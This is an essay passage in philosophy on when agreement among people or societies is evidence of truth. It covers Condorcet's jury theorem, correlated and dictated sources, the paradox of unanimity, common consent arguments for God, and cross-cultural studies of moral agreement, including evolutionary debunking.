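The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than 1/2, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

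If three voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority is right with probability 0.648. For 101 such voters the probability is about 0.98. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51 per cent of the time would almost never choose the wrong answer. No real electorate is that reliable, and they conclude that the premise of independence is usually false.

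As with Lewis's witnesses, agreement here only amplifies credibility that each voter already has, and how far it does so depends on independence.

If two of the three voters simply copy the third, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, like the person they copy. As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, put it, a majority that blindly follows an opinion leader is no wiser than the leader. Partial copying does some of the same damage. Let each follower copy the leader half the time and otherwise make an independent judgement that is right 60 per cent of the time. When the leader is right, each follower is right with probability 0.8, and when the leader is wrong, with probability 0.3. The majority is then right with probability

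0.6 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.612,

although each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time.

### Common causes of belief

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. All of them read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. If a recession is coming and one economist fails to predict it, the evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to fail too. The common cause can also be something other than evidence. In another of their examples, sunny weather makes every juror in a trial more lenient.

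Their remedy comes from a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If several events do not affect one another, any correlation between them is due to common causes and disappears once we hold those causes fixed. Conditional independence, as we have used it so far, holds fixed only whether C is true. Dietrich and Spiekermann hold fixed all the other common causes as well, including the shared evidence, the shared theories and the weather. If Z stands for all of these, the equation we can reasonably expect to be true is

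Pr(W₁ and W₂ | C, Z) = Pr(W₁ | C, Z) × Pr(W₂ | C, Z),

and the same equation without Z will often be false.

This makes independence more plausible but competence less so, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as a fundamental tension. People may be right more often than not overall, yet usually wrong when their shared evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with questions that are equally likely to be easy or difficult. Each adviser is right with probability 0.99 on an easy question and 0.49 on a difficult one, which averages 0.74. A large enough panel will almost certainly get an easy question right and a difficult one wrong, because slightly more than half its members will tend to be mistaken on the difficult one. With 1,001 advisers the majority is right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a single adviser,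 and the majority's figure falls towards 50 per cent as the panel grows.

Larger groups do improve under a weaker assumption about competence, that voters find questions easy at least as often as they find them correspondingly difficult. But the improvement has a limit. If 80 per cent of questions are easy and 20 per cent are difficult, the probability that the majority is right approaches 0.8 as the group grows. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that sharing evidence in this way is normal in courtrooms and common in expert panels. The evidence the jurors all saw is a common cause of their opinions, and adding jurors doesn't make that evidence less misleading.

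Natural selection plays the same role in an evolutionary debunking argument. Given that selection favoured a belief in every population, the remaining influences on each population may well be independent. But the debunker argues that, given the same fact about selection, none of the populations does better than chance at reaching the truth.

### How many independent sources a group is worth

When people estimate a quantity, such as the temperature of a room, a standard formula in statistics measures how much their agreement loses through correlation. Suppose n unbiased estimates each have variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

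v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m uncorrelated estimates would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent sources. A thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than 2, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

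The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide to votes. In the example with easy and difficult questions, the correlation between two advisers' correctness is about 0.32, so by the formula a panel of any size is worth at most about three independent advisers. Three independent advisers who were each right 74 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority 83 per cent of the time, but a very large panel is right only about half the time. The correlation between pairs of advisers doesn't measure how often most of the panel is wrong, which in this example is on half the questions.

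The value of r is also hard to estimate. Researchers can estimate it when they know the right answers, as they have for the errors of different language models, but there is no agreed list of moral truths to score societies against.

### A chance that one source dictated every report

We are usually unsure whether several sources are independent or really a single source. We can add this doubt to the earlier example, where a question has ten equally likely answers and each source separately has a 0.1 chance of tracking the truth and otherwise picks an answer at random. In that example, one report raises the probability of claim C from 0.10 to 0.19, and three agreeing reports raise it to 0.51.

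Now let there be a 0.1 chance that one source dictated every report. That source is no better or worse than the others, so it gives the answer C with probability 0.19 if C is true and 0.09 if it is false, and everyone else repeats it. The probability of three reports of C is therefore

0.9 × 0.19³ + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.00617 + 0.01900 = 0.02517 if C is true,

0.9 × 0.09³ + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.00066 + 0.00900 = 0.00966 if C is false.

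Since C had a prior probability of 0.1, its probability after the three reports is

(0.1 × 0.02517) / (0.1 × 0.02517 + 0.9 × 0.00966) = 0.22.

For five reports, the same calculation with fifth powers gives 0.01922 if C is true and 0.00901 if it is false, so the probability of C is 0.19, which is no higher than it would be after one report.

| Agreeing reports | Probability of C if the sources are certainly separate | Probability of C with a 0.1 chance of dictation | Probability that one source dictated the reports |
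|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.997 |

The last column explains the fall. Separate sources of this quality seldom give the same answer, but sources that repeat a dictated answer always do, so each further agreeing report makes dictation more likely. Even if the initial chance of dictation is much smaller, at one in a thousand, the probability of C peaks at 0.52 after four reports and then declines towards 0.19.

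### The paradox of unanimity

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect, often called the paradox of unanimity, in several settings. One example is a Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element that a laboratory test detects with an error rate of 30 per cent. But in both countries, makers added large amounts of the element to 1 per cent of pots, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time. As positive results accumulate, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 0.95 after five tests and then falls back towards 0.5. An error-prone test is unlikely to produce a long unbroken run of positives, so such a run suggests that the maker added the element.

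The pot's probability returns to where it started because tests on a treated pot provide no evidence about its origin. In the dictation example, the probability returns to 0.19 because the source that dictates the reports has some credibility. The two cases correspond to different suspicions about agreeing populations. Agreement that comes from a common source provides no evidence if the source has no connection to the truth, but if the source tracks the truth to some degree, the agreement provides about as much evidence as the source would alone.

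Gunn and colleagues also consider police line-ups. In the experiments they used, witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time, and the researchers estimated that they would pick an innocent suspect 13 per cent of the time. They assumed that in a badly run line-up, where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time regardless of guilt. If 1 per cent of line-ups are biased in this way and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 per cent, however many witnesses agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

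Whether unanimity is suspicious depends on how often honest and separate witnesses would agree. If each has a 52 per cent chance of identifying a guilty stranger in a fair line-up, thirteen witnesses would all do so only about once in 5,000 attempts. But if the suspect had held them hostage for a month, Derek Abbott points out in *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), we would expect them all to recognise their kidnapper. Similarly, near-universal agreement on a moral question is suspicious only if competent judges would often have got it wrong.

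Dissent can therefore make the majority's view more credible. Gunn and colleagues cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if every judge condemned him. In the dictation example, suppose four sources report C and a fifth gives a different answer. Nobody can have dictated all five reports, so we can treat the sources as separate. The probability of C is then 0.66, compared with only 0.19 when all five report C. Dissent raises the probability this much only because the example assumes that either all the reports were dictated or none were. A shared influence that affected most of the reports but missed a few could also produce four agreeing answers and one dissenter.

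Agreement can also indicate truth when the common influence is weaker. Gunn and colleagues note that if positive results were slightly more common among treated British pots than among treated Italian ones, the probability of British origin would fall at first but eventually rise towards 1 as positive results accumulated. Agreement among enough societies might overcome a shared bias in the same way, provided that each society's belief remained at least slightly sensitive to the truth.

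### Believers who rely on other believers

Some sources merely repeat what they hear, but more often a person thinks about a view before accepting it. Philosophers disagree about how much such a person's agreement adds. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* discusses a test from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru teaches, so that their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. On Goldman's test, a second believer adds weight only to the extent that they are more likely to agree with the first if the claim is true than if it is false. Huemer needed the same inequality for individually worthless reports.

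A follower who accepts everything is certain to agree whether the guru's claim is true or false. One who thinks critically might accept 90 per cent of the guru's true claims and 60 per cent of the false ones, which gives this follower's agreement a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey emphasises cases like this. She argues that a person who depends on someone else for a belief can still use their own judgement, for example by watching for signs that the source is unreliable, and that such a person's agreement should count.

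Barnett (2017), in *Belief dependence*, asks instead whether we should have expected the believers to agree. If we could have been certain beforehand that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one person's belief alone. This follows from Goldman's test, since agreement that was certain to happen would have happened whether or not C is true. The same applies to people who never influenced one another. Two flawless calculators are sure to display the same sum, so anyone who knows they are flawless learns nothing by checking the second.

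Barnett and Lackey can agree about the critical follower, who might have rejected the guru's claim. But a follower's agreement is valuable only if the follower is more likely to reject the claim when it is false than when it is true. A follower who tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each of the guru's claims is unpredictable, yet the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a research plan from Uppsala University, proposes a different idea of independence, on which we might call two people's beliefs independent to the extent that they are not open to the same doubts about reliability. In its example, followers inherit every doubt we have about their guru. This idea fits debunking well because it covers populations that have never met, such as the social species on separate planets. But two short-sighted witnesses may still misread a sign in different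 ways. A doubt that applies to both witnesses weakens the evidence from their agreement only if it also gives us reason to expect them to make the same mistake.

### Hudson's attack on convergence

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, rejects the idea that reaching the same conclusion in several different ways gains us anything. In one of his arguments, a scientist runs an experiment that supports claim A and repeats it the next day with a trivial change. Hudson contends that if we assume A is true, the first result makes no difference to the probability that the second will support A. The runs would then be conditionally independent, and the scientist could make A as probable as it can ever become just by repeating the experiment. Hudson thinks this is absurd, because scientists choose their methods with great care.

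The ten-answer example shows where this goes wrong. An instrument might have a 0.1 chance of tracking the truth and otherwise stick at a random answer, which it displays on every run. If C is true, the probability that it displays C on the first run is 0.19. Once it has done so, it is certain to display C again. The runs are therefore not conditionally independent, and the probability of C stays at 0.19 however many times we repeat the experiment. Repetition does help if the errors differ each time, as with a scale whose readings fluctuate randomly around the true weight, but that is not absurd.

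Hudson suggests that the problem comes from ignoring common causes unrelated to the truth. This is a fair criticism of people who assume conditional independence without checking for such causes. It applies less to calculations like those for the pot and the dictated reports, which include a common cause and show how much support it removes.

In another of Hudson's cases, three people in the sixteenth century believe that the sun goes round the earth. One trusts the Church, another finds Copernicus unconvincing and the third has read Ptolemy. Their reasons differ, but they are all wrong. Hudson argues that if we dismiss their agreement as a product of the intellectual climate the Church created, we must also dismiss the agreement of three people today who believe the opposite for different reasons, since they live in a climate that science created. This does not follow, because one climate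 may have been more likely than the other to produce its belief if that belief was false. If the earth did not go round the sun, modern astronomers would very probably have noticed, whereas sixteenth-century scholars had no telescopes and could more easily have missed their error. In both cases the three people may add little to the evidence their culture provides, but modern culture provides better evidence.

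Hudson also discusses ten witnesses who all report the same six characters from a taxi's licence plate. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought such detailed agreement would be strong evidence even if no witness was especially reliable. Hudson supposes the driver has a trick plate that displays false characters. The witnesses would then agree because they all saw the same display, and the real number would play no part in their agreement.

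If one plate in 10,000 is a trick plate, the chance of encountering one matters very little. Agreement among witnesses can make it practically certain that the plate displayed those characters, and can raise the probability that they are the real ones to about 0.9999. On the debunker's view, by contrast, every population has seen the equivalent of a trick plate because of natural selection.

Hudson's alternative is to use different reliable methods to discover different properties of a thing, then see whether those properties fit together. A sweet taste, a whitish interior and a crunchy texture together suggest an apple. Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus fitted badly with the older astronomy, exposing an error that further agreement would have left hidden. This approach is useful for investigating contested claims, but it requires each method to be at least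 minimally reliable, so it cannot support beliefs that have no individual credibility.

### When a consensus reflects knowledge

Miller argues that people who have no other way of checking a claim may infer that it is true from a consensus among researchers when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the consensus. The main rival explanations are luck, evidence or biases that mislead everyone, and motives unrelated to truth. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on radiation that concealed serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject.

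Miller proposes three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation of agreement. First, the parties must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they agree on the same thing. Miller calls this social calibration, and cites a possible failure of it at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates may have agreed only because they could interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" differently. Second, varied lines of evidence must all seem to support the conclusion (apparent consilience). Third, the parties must be socially diverse.

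Miller uses an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer to argue that diversity matters even when the evidence is varied. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. Then it turns out that tobacco companies paid for all the research. The evidence still looks varied, but the companies may have produced the whole consensus, much as one source might have dictated every report. This explanation would be less plausible if researchers without such funding reached the same conclusion.

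Agreement can be misleading even without a common source. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that a large, varied group is unlikely to agree on a false conclusion if its members are not coerced and share no bias. Miller doubts this because different biases can favour the same error. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the main cause was a bacterium. Three largely unrelated influences helped the mistaken view survive: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from ongoing antacid treatment than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

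Miller's conditions can be met to varying degrees, and he stresses that a consensus that fails them may still be correct. Its members may have good reasons for their view, but their agreement gives outsiders no further reason to accept it.

Societies meet these conditions less easily than researchers do. Two societies that both condemn murder may disagree about which killings count as murder, and a belief that rests on intuition alone is not supported by varied lines of evidence. Diversity can rule out an influence only if some of the parties escaped it. Someone who suspects that tobacco money influenced a finding can look for researchers who never received any, but natural selection has shaped every human society.

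## Beliefs found in nearly every society: God and rules of cooperation

### Mill's presumption

The oldest arguments from agreement concern God. Plato's *Laws* contains one, and Cicero, Calvin and Grotius treated the near-universal belief in God or gods as a reason to share it. Philosophers call this the common consent argument. It had almost vanished from academic philosophy by the end of the twentieth century, but a few philosophers have since revived it, including Kelly (2011) in *Consensus Gentium*.

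Kelly opens with a remark from John Stuart Mill's essay *Theism*. Mill thought the human intellect was weak but not essentially corrupt, so he presumed a widely held opinion to be true until someone rebutted the presumption by "assigning some other real or possible cause for its prevalence".

It may seem odd that a merely possible cause could be enough, but the likelihood ratio shows how it could. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that belief in God would be widespread with probability 0.8 if God exists and 0.05 if not. The ratio is 16. Someone then suggests that human minds tend to invent gods, which would make widespread belief 0.8 probable even without God. A person who thinks this suggestion as likely as not must now put the probability of widespread belief without God at

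0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425,

and the ratio drops to 1.9. Nobody has shown that the suggestion is true. Kelly compares the effect of Darwin's theory on the argument that only a designer could explain why organisms suit their surroundings so well. Once a plausible alternative existed, the argument was weaker, even for people who had no reason to prefer the alternative. The effect is reversible too. If further research cut the chance that minds invent gods in this way to 0.1, the ratio would climb back to 6.4.

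Mill also dismissed other people's opinions as "second-hand evidence", which should only prompt a thinker to look for the reasons behind them. Kelly thinks this undervalues those opinions. Someone who has examined all the reasons may still have misjudged them, and other people's opinions are evidence about whether they have.

### What universal belief rules out

Kelly claims only that a large majority's belief in God is significant evidence that God exists, and that other evidence, such as the amount of evil in the world, could outweigh it. Universal belief would be impressive because an odd upbringing, an unusual experience or a quirk of judgement may explain why one person believes, but not why everybody does, whatever their history.

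Something everybody has in common could still explain why belief in God is so widespread, whether or not the belief is true. Kelly imagines scientists discovering that belief in God helped people's ancestors survive, for reasons unrelated to its truth, and that everyone is now born with it. Universal belief would then lose its force as evidence that God exists. Kelly infers that the argument from widespread belief is stronger if people acquire the belief from experience than if they are born with it, because this kind of evolutionary explanation is unavailable for a belief acquired from experience.

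That inference seems hasty. *Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God* (Hunt 2022) describes a rival explanation that combines inheritance and experience. Mistaking a stick for a snake does little harm, while mistaking a snake for a stick may be fatal, so selection favoured people who were too ready to see living things around them. Their descendants see minds in shadows and lucky coincidences. On this account, people get their beliefs about gods from experience, but an inborn bias has distorted that experience in much the same way for everyone.

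The best objection, according to Kelly, is that believers did not reach their belief independently. Nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. Kelly replies that peoples with little contact nevertheless arrived at something recognisable as religious belief, and that people who learn a religion from their parents can abandon it later, so its persistence needs explaining even where its origin doesn't. Kelly adds that Freud and Marx must have agreed that copying doesn't explain everything, since otherwise they would have had no need to propose that belief in God satisfies a wish for a father or consoles the poor.

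The persistence of a belief is evidence for it only if people would have been more likely to drop it had it been false. This condition plausibly holds for simple arithmetic, which anyone can check by counting. It is much less clear that it holds for belief in God, because few people ever test God's existence in a comparable way, and a belief that consoles people may persist for that reason alone.

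Kelly mentions a more general difficulty in a footnote, which the philosopher Hartry Field had pointed out. If we know that two people will respond to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement is one piece of evidence, not two, even if neither influenced the other. Isolated peoples all have human minds, and to the extent that those minds are bound to respond alike to thunder, death and good fortune, a belief shared by a hundred isolated peoples is little more evidence than the same belief held by one.

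### Braddock's comparison of theism and naturalism

Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, defends a bolder version. It concerns belief in a High God, the anthropologists' term for a supreme being who created everything or governs it. Braddock estimates that about 90 per cent of people alive today believe in one, while Hunt's count for belief in a single God is nearer 80 per cent. Braddock then asks whether such widespread belief is more surprising on theism or on naturalism, the view that there are no supernatural agents. Written as a likelihood ratio, Braddock's claim is that

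Pr(widespread belief | theism) / Pr(widespread belief | naturalism)

is greater than 1.

Braddock thinks widespread belief is likely if God exists, because a loving God who wanted a relationship with human beings would make belief widely available. Critics answer that such a God would have made it universal. Matheson, in *The Common Consent Argument*, replies with the example of someone who hires a gardener to clear the weeds and comes home to find only 60 per cent of them gone. The result is disappointing, but the gardener's work is still the best explanation, because weeds seldom disappear by themselves. The reply answers this objection, since all that matters is how much more likely the observed level of belief is if God exists than if God doesn't. It is harder to answer Hunt's suspicion that people adjust their idea of what God would do to fit what they already know. If few people believed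 in God, believers might well have found a reason why God preferred it that way.

Braddock argues that the history of religion could easily have gone differently. The Greek worship of Zeus died out, and Christianity and Islam might have died out early too. Religions without a High God, or no religion at all, might have taken their place. If no God guided this history, it is surprising that it led nine in ten people to the same belief.

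The psychologist Ara Norenzayan has an explanation that would make widespread belief in God less surprising. After the invention of farming, people began to live in groups too large for members to monitor one another. Groups that believed in powerful gods who watched and punished them cooperated better, outcompeted other groups and passed on their beliefs. Braddock objects that a belief in karma could have had the same effect, and that Norenzayan doesn't claim to have found the only cause. Even if the theory fully explained the belief, Braddock adds, theism would contribute a further cause, so widespread belief would still be more likely if God exists.

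This last point may be right, but it provides very little evidence for God's existence. If Norenzayan's process alone made widespread belief 0.8 probable, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, even if God's existence guaranteed widespread belief.

### Inborn tendencies and the spread of religions

Braddock uses the cognitive science of religion to argue that believers are suitably independent. Children in different cultures tend to see nature as the work of a designer, and adults readily accept the idea of invisible agents with great knowledge and power. Braddock concludes that belief in a High God doesn't trace back to a few original teachers. Believers also don't simply accept what they hear. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans that Braddock cites, 29 per cent of the reasons people gave for believing concerned the beauty, complexity or apparent design of the world, and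 only 7 per cent concerned their upbringing.

Braddock's answer to one objection is hard to combine with the argument from surprise, because it strengthens the other objection. The more strongly human psychology inclines people towards a High God, the less surprising it is, if naturalism is true, that most people believe in one. If psychology has little influence and the outcome depended on accidents of history, then people agree because a few religions happened to spread, and they did not reach the belief independently.

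Braddock also replies that creatures inclined to believe in God are more likely to evolve if God exists. That could be true, but the argument would then rest on a single fact about human psychology rather than on the agreement of billions of believers.

The psychological explanation also has a gap. Matheson quotes the philosopher Jason Marsh, who points out that an overactive tendency to detect agents gives no reason to expect belief in one supreme God. It would more naturally produce belief in a great variety of spirits, ancestors and minor deities. Marsh takes this as evidence against the idea that God used such a mechanism to make himself known. It also means the mechanism alone cannot explain the agreement Braddock describes.

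History can fill much of that gap. According to Hunt, about 31 per cent of the world's people are Christians and 25 per cent are Muslims. Both religions grew out of the traditions of ancient Israel, so more than half of the world's population owes its idea of God largely to one small region. Braddock quotes the philosopher Tiddy Smith, who says the idea often spread from there through war, bribery and enslavement. Smith has argued elsewhere that the strongest common consent argument supports the existence of nature spirits, because peoples who had never met believed in them. Few defenders of the argument would welcome that conclusion, but it follows if we count separate origins instead of believers.

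Warman and De Brasi, in *Religious Belief and the Wisdom of Crowds*, try a different defence, based on Condorcet's jury theorem. Believers need only be slightly more likely than not to be right about God, because the majority view in a large group of independent judges is then very likely to be right. They argue that even if the world consisted of hundreds of thousands of sects whose members blindly followed their leaders, each sect would still contribute an independent opinion. They also expect people's biases to differ and so cancel out. But biases that differ in strength don't cancel out if they incline people towards the same answer. Warman and De Brasi accept that their argument would face a problem if a psychological cause common to everyone successfully explained religious belief.

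Agreement about God may still provide some support for the belief, because nobody has shown that the psychological and historical explanations are complete. But it provides only as much support as a handful of traditions could, and believers and naturalists disagree about whether even those few track the truth.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Agreement about morality has one advantage over agreement about God, because nobody thinks missionaries from one region taught the world to value courage or look after children. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, one of the most systematic studies of moral agreement, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested their theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of living together. Game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, distinguishes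 several situations in which everyone can gain by cooperating. Curry and colleagues use it to derive seven kinds of cooperation and predict that people everywhere will regard the matching behaviour as good.

| Problem | Behaviour the theory expects people to call good |
|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Caring for children, helping family, avoiding inbreeding |
| Coordinating with a group | Forming friendships, favouring one's own group, following local customs |
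| Exchanging favours over time | Returning favours, taking revenge, making amends |
| Settling a contest by showing strength | Bravery, fortitude, skill |
| Settling a contest by giving way | Humility, obedience, respect for superiors |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Compromise, equal shares |
| Recognising who had something first | Respecting other people's property |

The sample takes one well-documented society from each of 60 cultural areas in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of writing by anthropologists and other observers. Coders read passages about ethics from more than 600 sources and recorded whether each passage presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed dominance and a lack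 of fear. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region of the world. Curry concluded in a World Economic Forum article (2019) that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

The evidence supports a weaker claim. If no observer recorded disapproval of a behaviour in a society, its members may still not have cared much about it. Some of the earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues review show how much enthusiasm varies. Loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures, but loyalty within ethnic groups was at least moderate in only 45 of 86. Revenge was a duty in 48 of 80. In a larger survey, 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a whole kin group legitimate.

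The theory is also hard to refute. It is compatible with people condemning cooperation that damages some larger form of cooperation, such as loyalty among bank robbers, and praising a refusal to cooperate that serves a larger form, as when an employee disobeys orders by reporting a crime. These qualifications are sensible, but a determined defender could probably find some larger form of cooperation behind many apparent exceptions.

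Another worry is that anthropologists, rather than the people of the 60 societies, reported the societies' values to the archive, and many of these anthropologists had similar training and similar ideas about what counts as ethics. Kelly mentions a similar old dispute over whether the peoples European travellers met really believed in God or whether the travellers had read their own belief into what they saw. When observers share expectations, those expectations can make their reports agree even if the societies themselves never met.

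This agreement covers revenge, obedience to superiors and favouring one's own group, as well as fairness and care for children. If near-universal approval is good evidence that fairness is right, it is presumably also good evidence that obedience and revenge are right.

### A machine reading of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the study to all 256 societies then in the archive. Coding by hand is slow, so they compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven kinds of cooperation and used a program to count those words in accounts of each society's morality. The method worked when they checked it against the earlier hand-coding. Again, most of the seven kinds appeared in most societies and in every region. In the larger sample, they also found minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living.

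The result makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual, but on other points it adds less than one might expect from the number of societies. Word counts show what a passage is about more reliably than whether the people described approve. The passages came from the same archive, so any bias that anthropologists share affects both studies. A search for seven kinds of morality also cannot measure how much of a society's morality falls outside them, so two societies may agree about all seven kinds of cooperation and disagree about most of what their members worry about. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts instead with inventories of acts that traditional societies believed would bring divine punishment, and questions whether theories of universal moral foundations capture the full range of concerns in non-Western societies.

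### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among about 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of those peoples had developed their customs independently. Some might have borrowed them from neighbours or inherited them from the same parent society. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem, and it is the same problem that arises when witnesses share a source.

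Correlations between related societies can greatly reduce the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose 256 societies fall into 16 families of 16, and any two societies in the same family have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated estimates, each family provides as much evidence as 16/(1 + 15 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent societies, so all 256 provide as much as about 30.

The simplest remedy is to choose societies that are far apart. Curry and colleagues' sample takes one society from each cultural area, and anthropologists built another widely used sample, of 186 societies, on a similar principle. This helps only if the boundaries between areas separate societies that developed their customs independently. Trade, conquest and missionaries carried customs from one area to another long before most anthropologists arrived.

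Researchers can also keep all the societies and correct for their relationships statistically. They can predict each society's customs from those of its neighbours and of societies that speak related languages, then examine what remains unexplained. Or they can use the family tree of the languages to estimate when a custom appeared or disappeared. If eight societies that forbid something all descend from one that forbade it, this second method counts one origin instead of eight.

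The corrections affect how much we can conclude from a lack of exceptions. If one society in twenty disapproved of some kind of cooperation, the chance of finding no disapproval among 60 independent societies would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. Finding none would then be good evidence that fewer than one society in twenty disapproves. If the 60 societies counted as only 20 independent ones, the chance would be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and finding none would be much weaker evidence.

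However, these methods don't work on a perfectly universal rule, because they compare societies that have a custom with societies that lack it. If every society has the rule, it could have originated only once, in some African population from which everyone alive descends. We can still ask, as Kelly does about religion, why no descendant society ever lost it. Something must have kept it in place for tens of thousands of years, but we cannot determine from the statistics whether that was its truth, its usefulness or an inherited feature of human minds.

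### Universality as a sign of an inborn bias

Realists and debunkers draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Matheson suggests that the best explanation for the widespread belief that being kind is good is that it is true. Hunt describes an argument from track record, which holds that beliefs shared by nearly everyone tend to be true because most people are right about such things as vegetables being healthy and 2 + 2 equaling 4. But we can check beliefs about food and numbers in other ways, and their good record does not show that widespread moral beliefs have an equally good one.

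In *The evolution of moral belief*, Dale (2022) instead takes universality as a sign of natural selection. Dale defends a model in which people inherit a general capacity for learning rules, along with biases that make some rules more likely to catch on than others. These biases are simple, often just a feeling of disgust or warmth, and culture turns them into particular rules.

Incest is Dale's main example. Almost every society on record forbids it in some form, and inbreeding harms offspring, so selection would have favored an aversion to it. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together in groups hardly ever married one another, though nobody told them not to. Dale suggests that people have an inborn aversion to sex with those they grew up with, which normally prevents incest but in this case applied to people who weren't related. The rules that societies build on the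 aversion vary a good deal. Some Bedouin encourage marriage between first cousins, while other peoples forbid marriage within the whole tribe.

Food taboos are a second example. In a study of 78 cultures, taboos applied to meat far more often than to any other food, although the forbidden animals differed from place to place. Meat is unusually likely to carry disease. Dale thinks we should expect an inborn bias to produce this kind of common theme with local variations. If taboos in one culture concerned food and sex, while those in another concerned the colour teal and the angle of people's feet, we would have no reason to suspect such a bias.

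Galton's problem matters as much to debunkers as to realists. Many Aboriginal cultures in Australia forbid a man to be alone with his mother-in-law, but these cultures are related to one another, so Dale does not infer a bias from their agreement. For that, the theme has to recur among cultures with no recent connection. A realist who removes the influence of borrowing and recent descent from the data therefore also helps the debunker, because agreement between independent cultures strengthens the case for an inborn cause, and an inborn cause makes the agreement poor evidence of moral truth.

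Dale concedes that biases determine less than Street's account requires. If selection gave people only vague likes and aversions, they may have more room to reflect on and correct them. But this is little help to the argument from agreement, because societies agree least on the beliefs that selection explains least well. They agree on the themes, where the biases are strong, and differ in the details, where reflection and culture have had more influence.

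### Doubts about the evolutionary explanation

Universality is not always evidence of natural selection. Dale mentions the standard counterexample of fire, which every known culture uses, although nobody supposes that people inherit a bias towards lighting fires. People use fire because they are intelligent and it is useful.

Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, think the same may be true of much of morality. They doubt that selection explains the content of moral beliefs in anything like the detail that Street supposes. One of their targets is the appeal to kin selection, the process by which genes spread because they make animals help relatives who carry the same genes. In its standard form, known as Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative only if

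r × B > C,

where r is the degree of relatedness, B the benefit to the relative and C the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so a sacrifice that costs 1 unit must bring a sibling more than 2. Below that, the same theory predicts that siblings will look after themselves. It does not straightforwardly predict a belief that the interests of relatives always count. Levy and Levy also stress that models of this kind explain how animals behave, and say nothing about what creatures believe.

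Levy and Levy then question how much societies really agree. Nearly every society has some rule against harming people, but the rules differ over who is protected. Some permit harm to outsiders, others to women or disabled people within the group. When experimenters asked people in many societies to divide money with a partner, they found that fairness mattered widely, but the size of the offers people made and accepted differed substantially. The shared rule may be no more specific than "do not harm others indiscriminately". Levy and Levy think natural selection isn't needed to explain that rule. It could be what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a good trick, an obvious solution to a common problem that intelligent creatures are likely to find independently, like covering one's head in strong sun.

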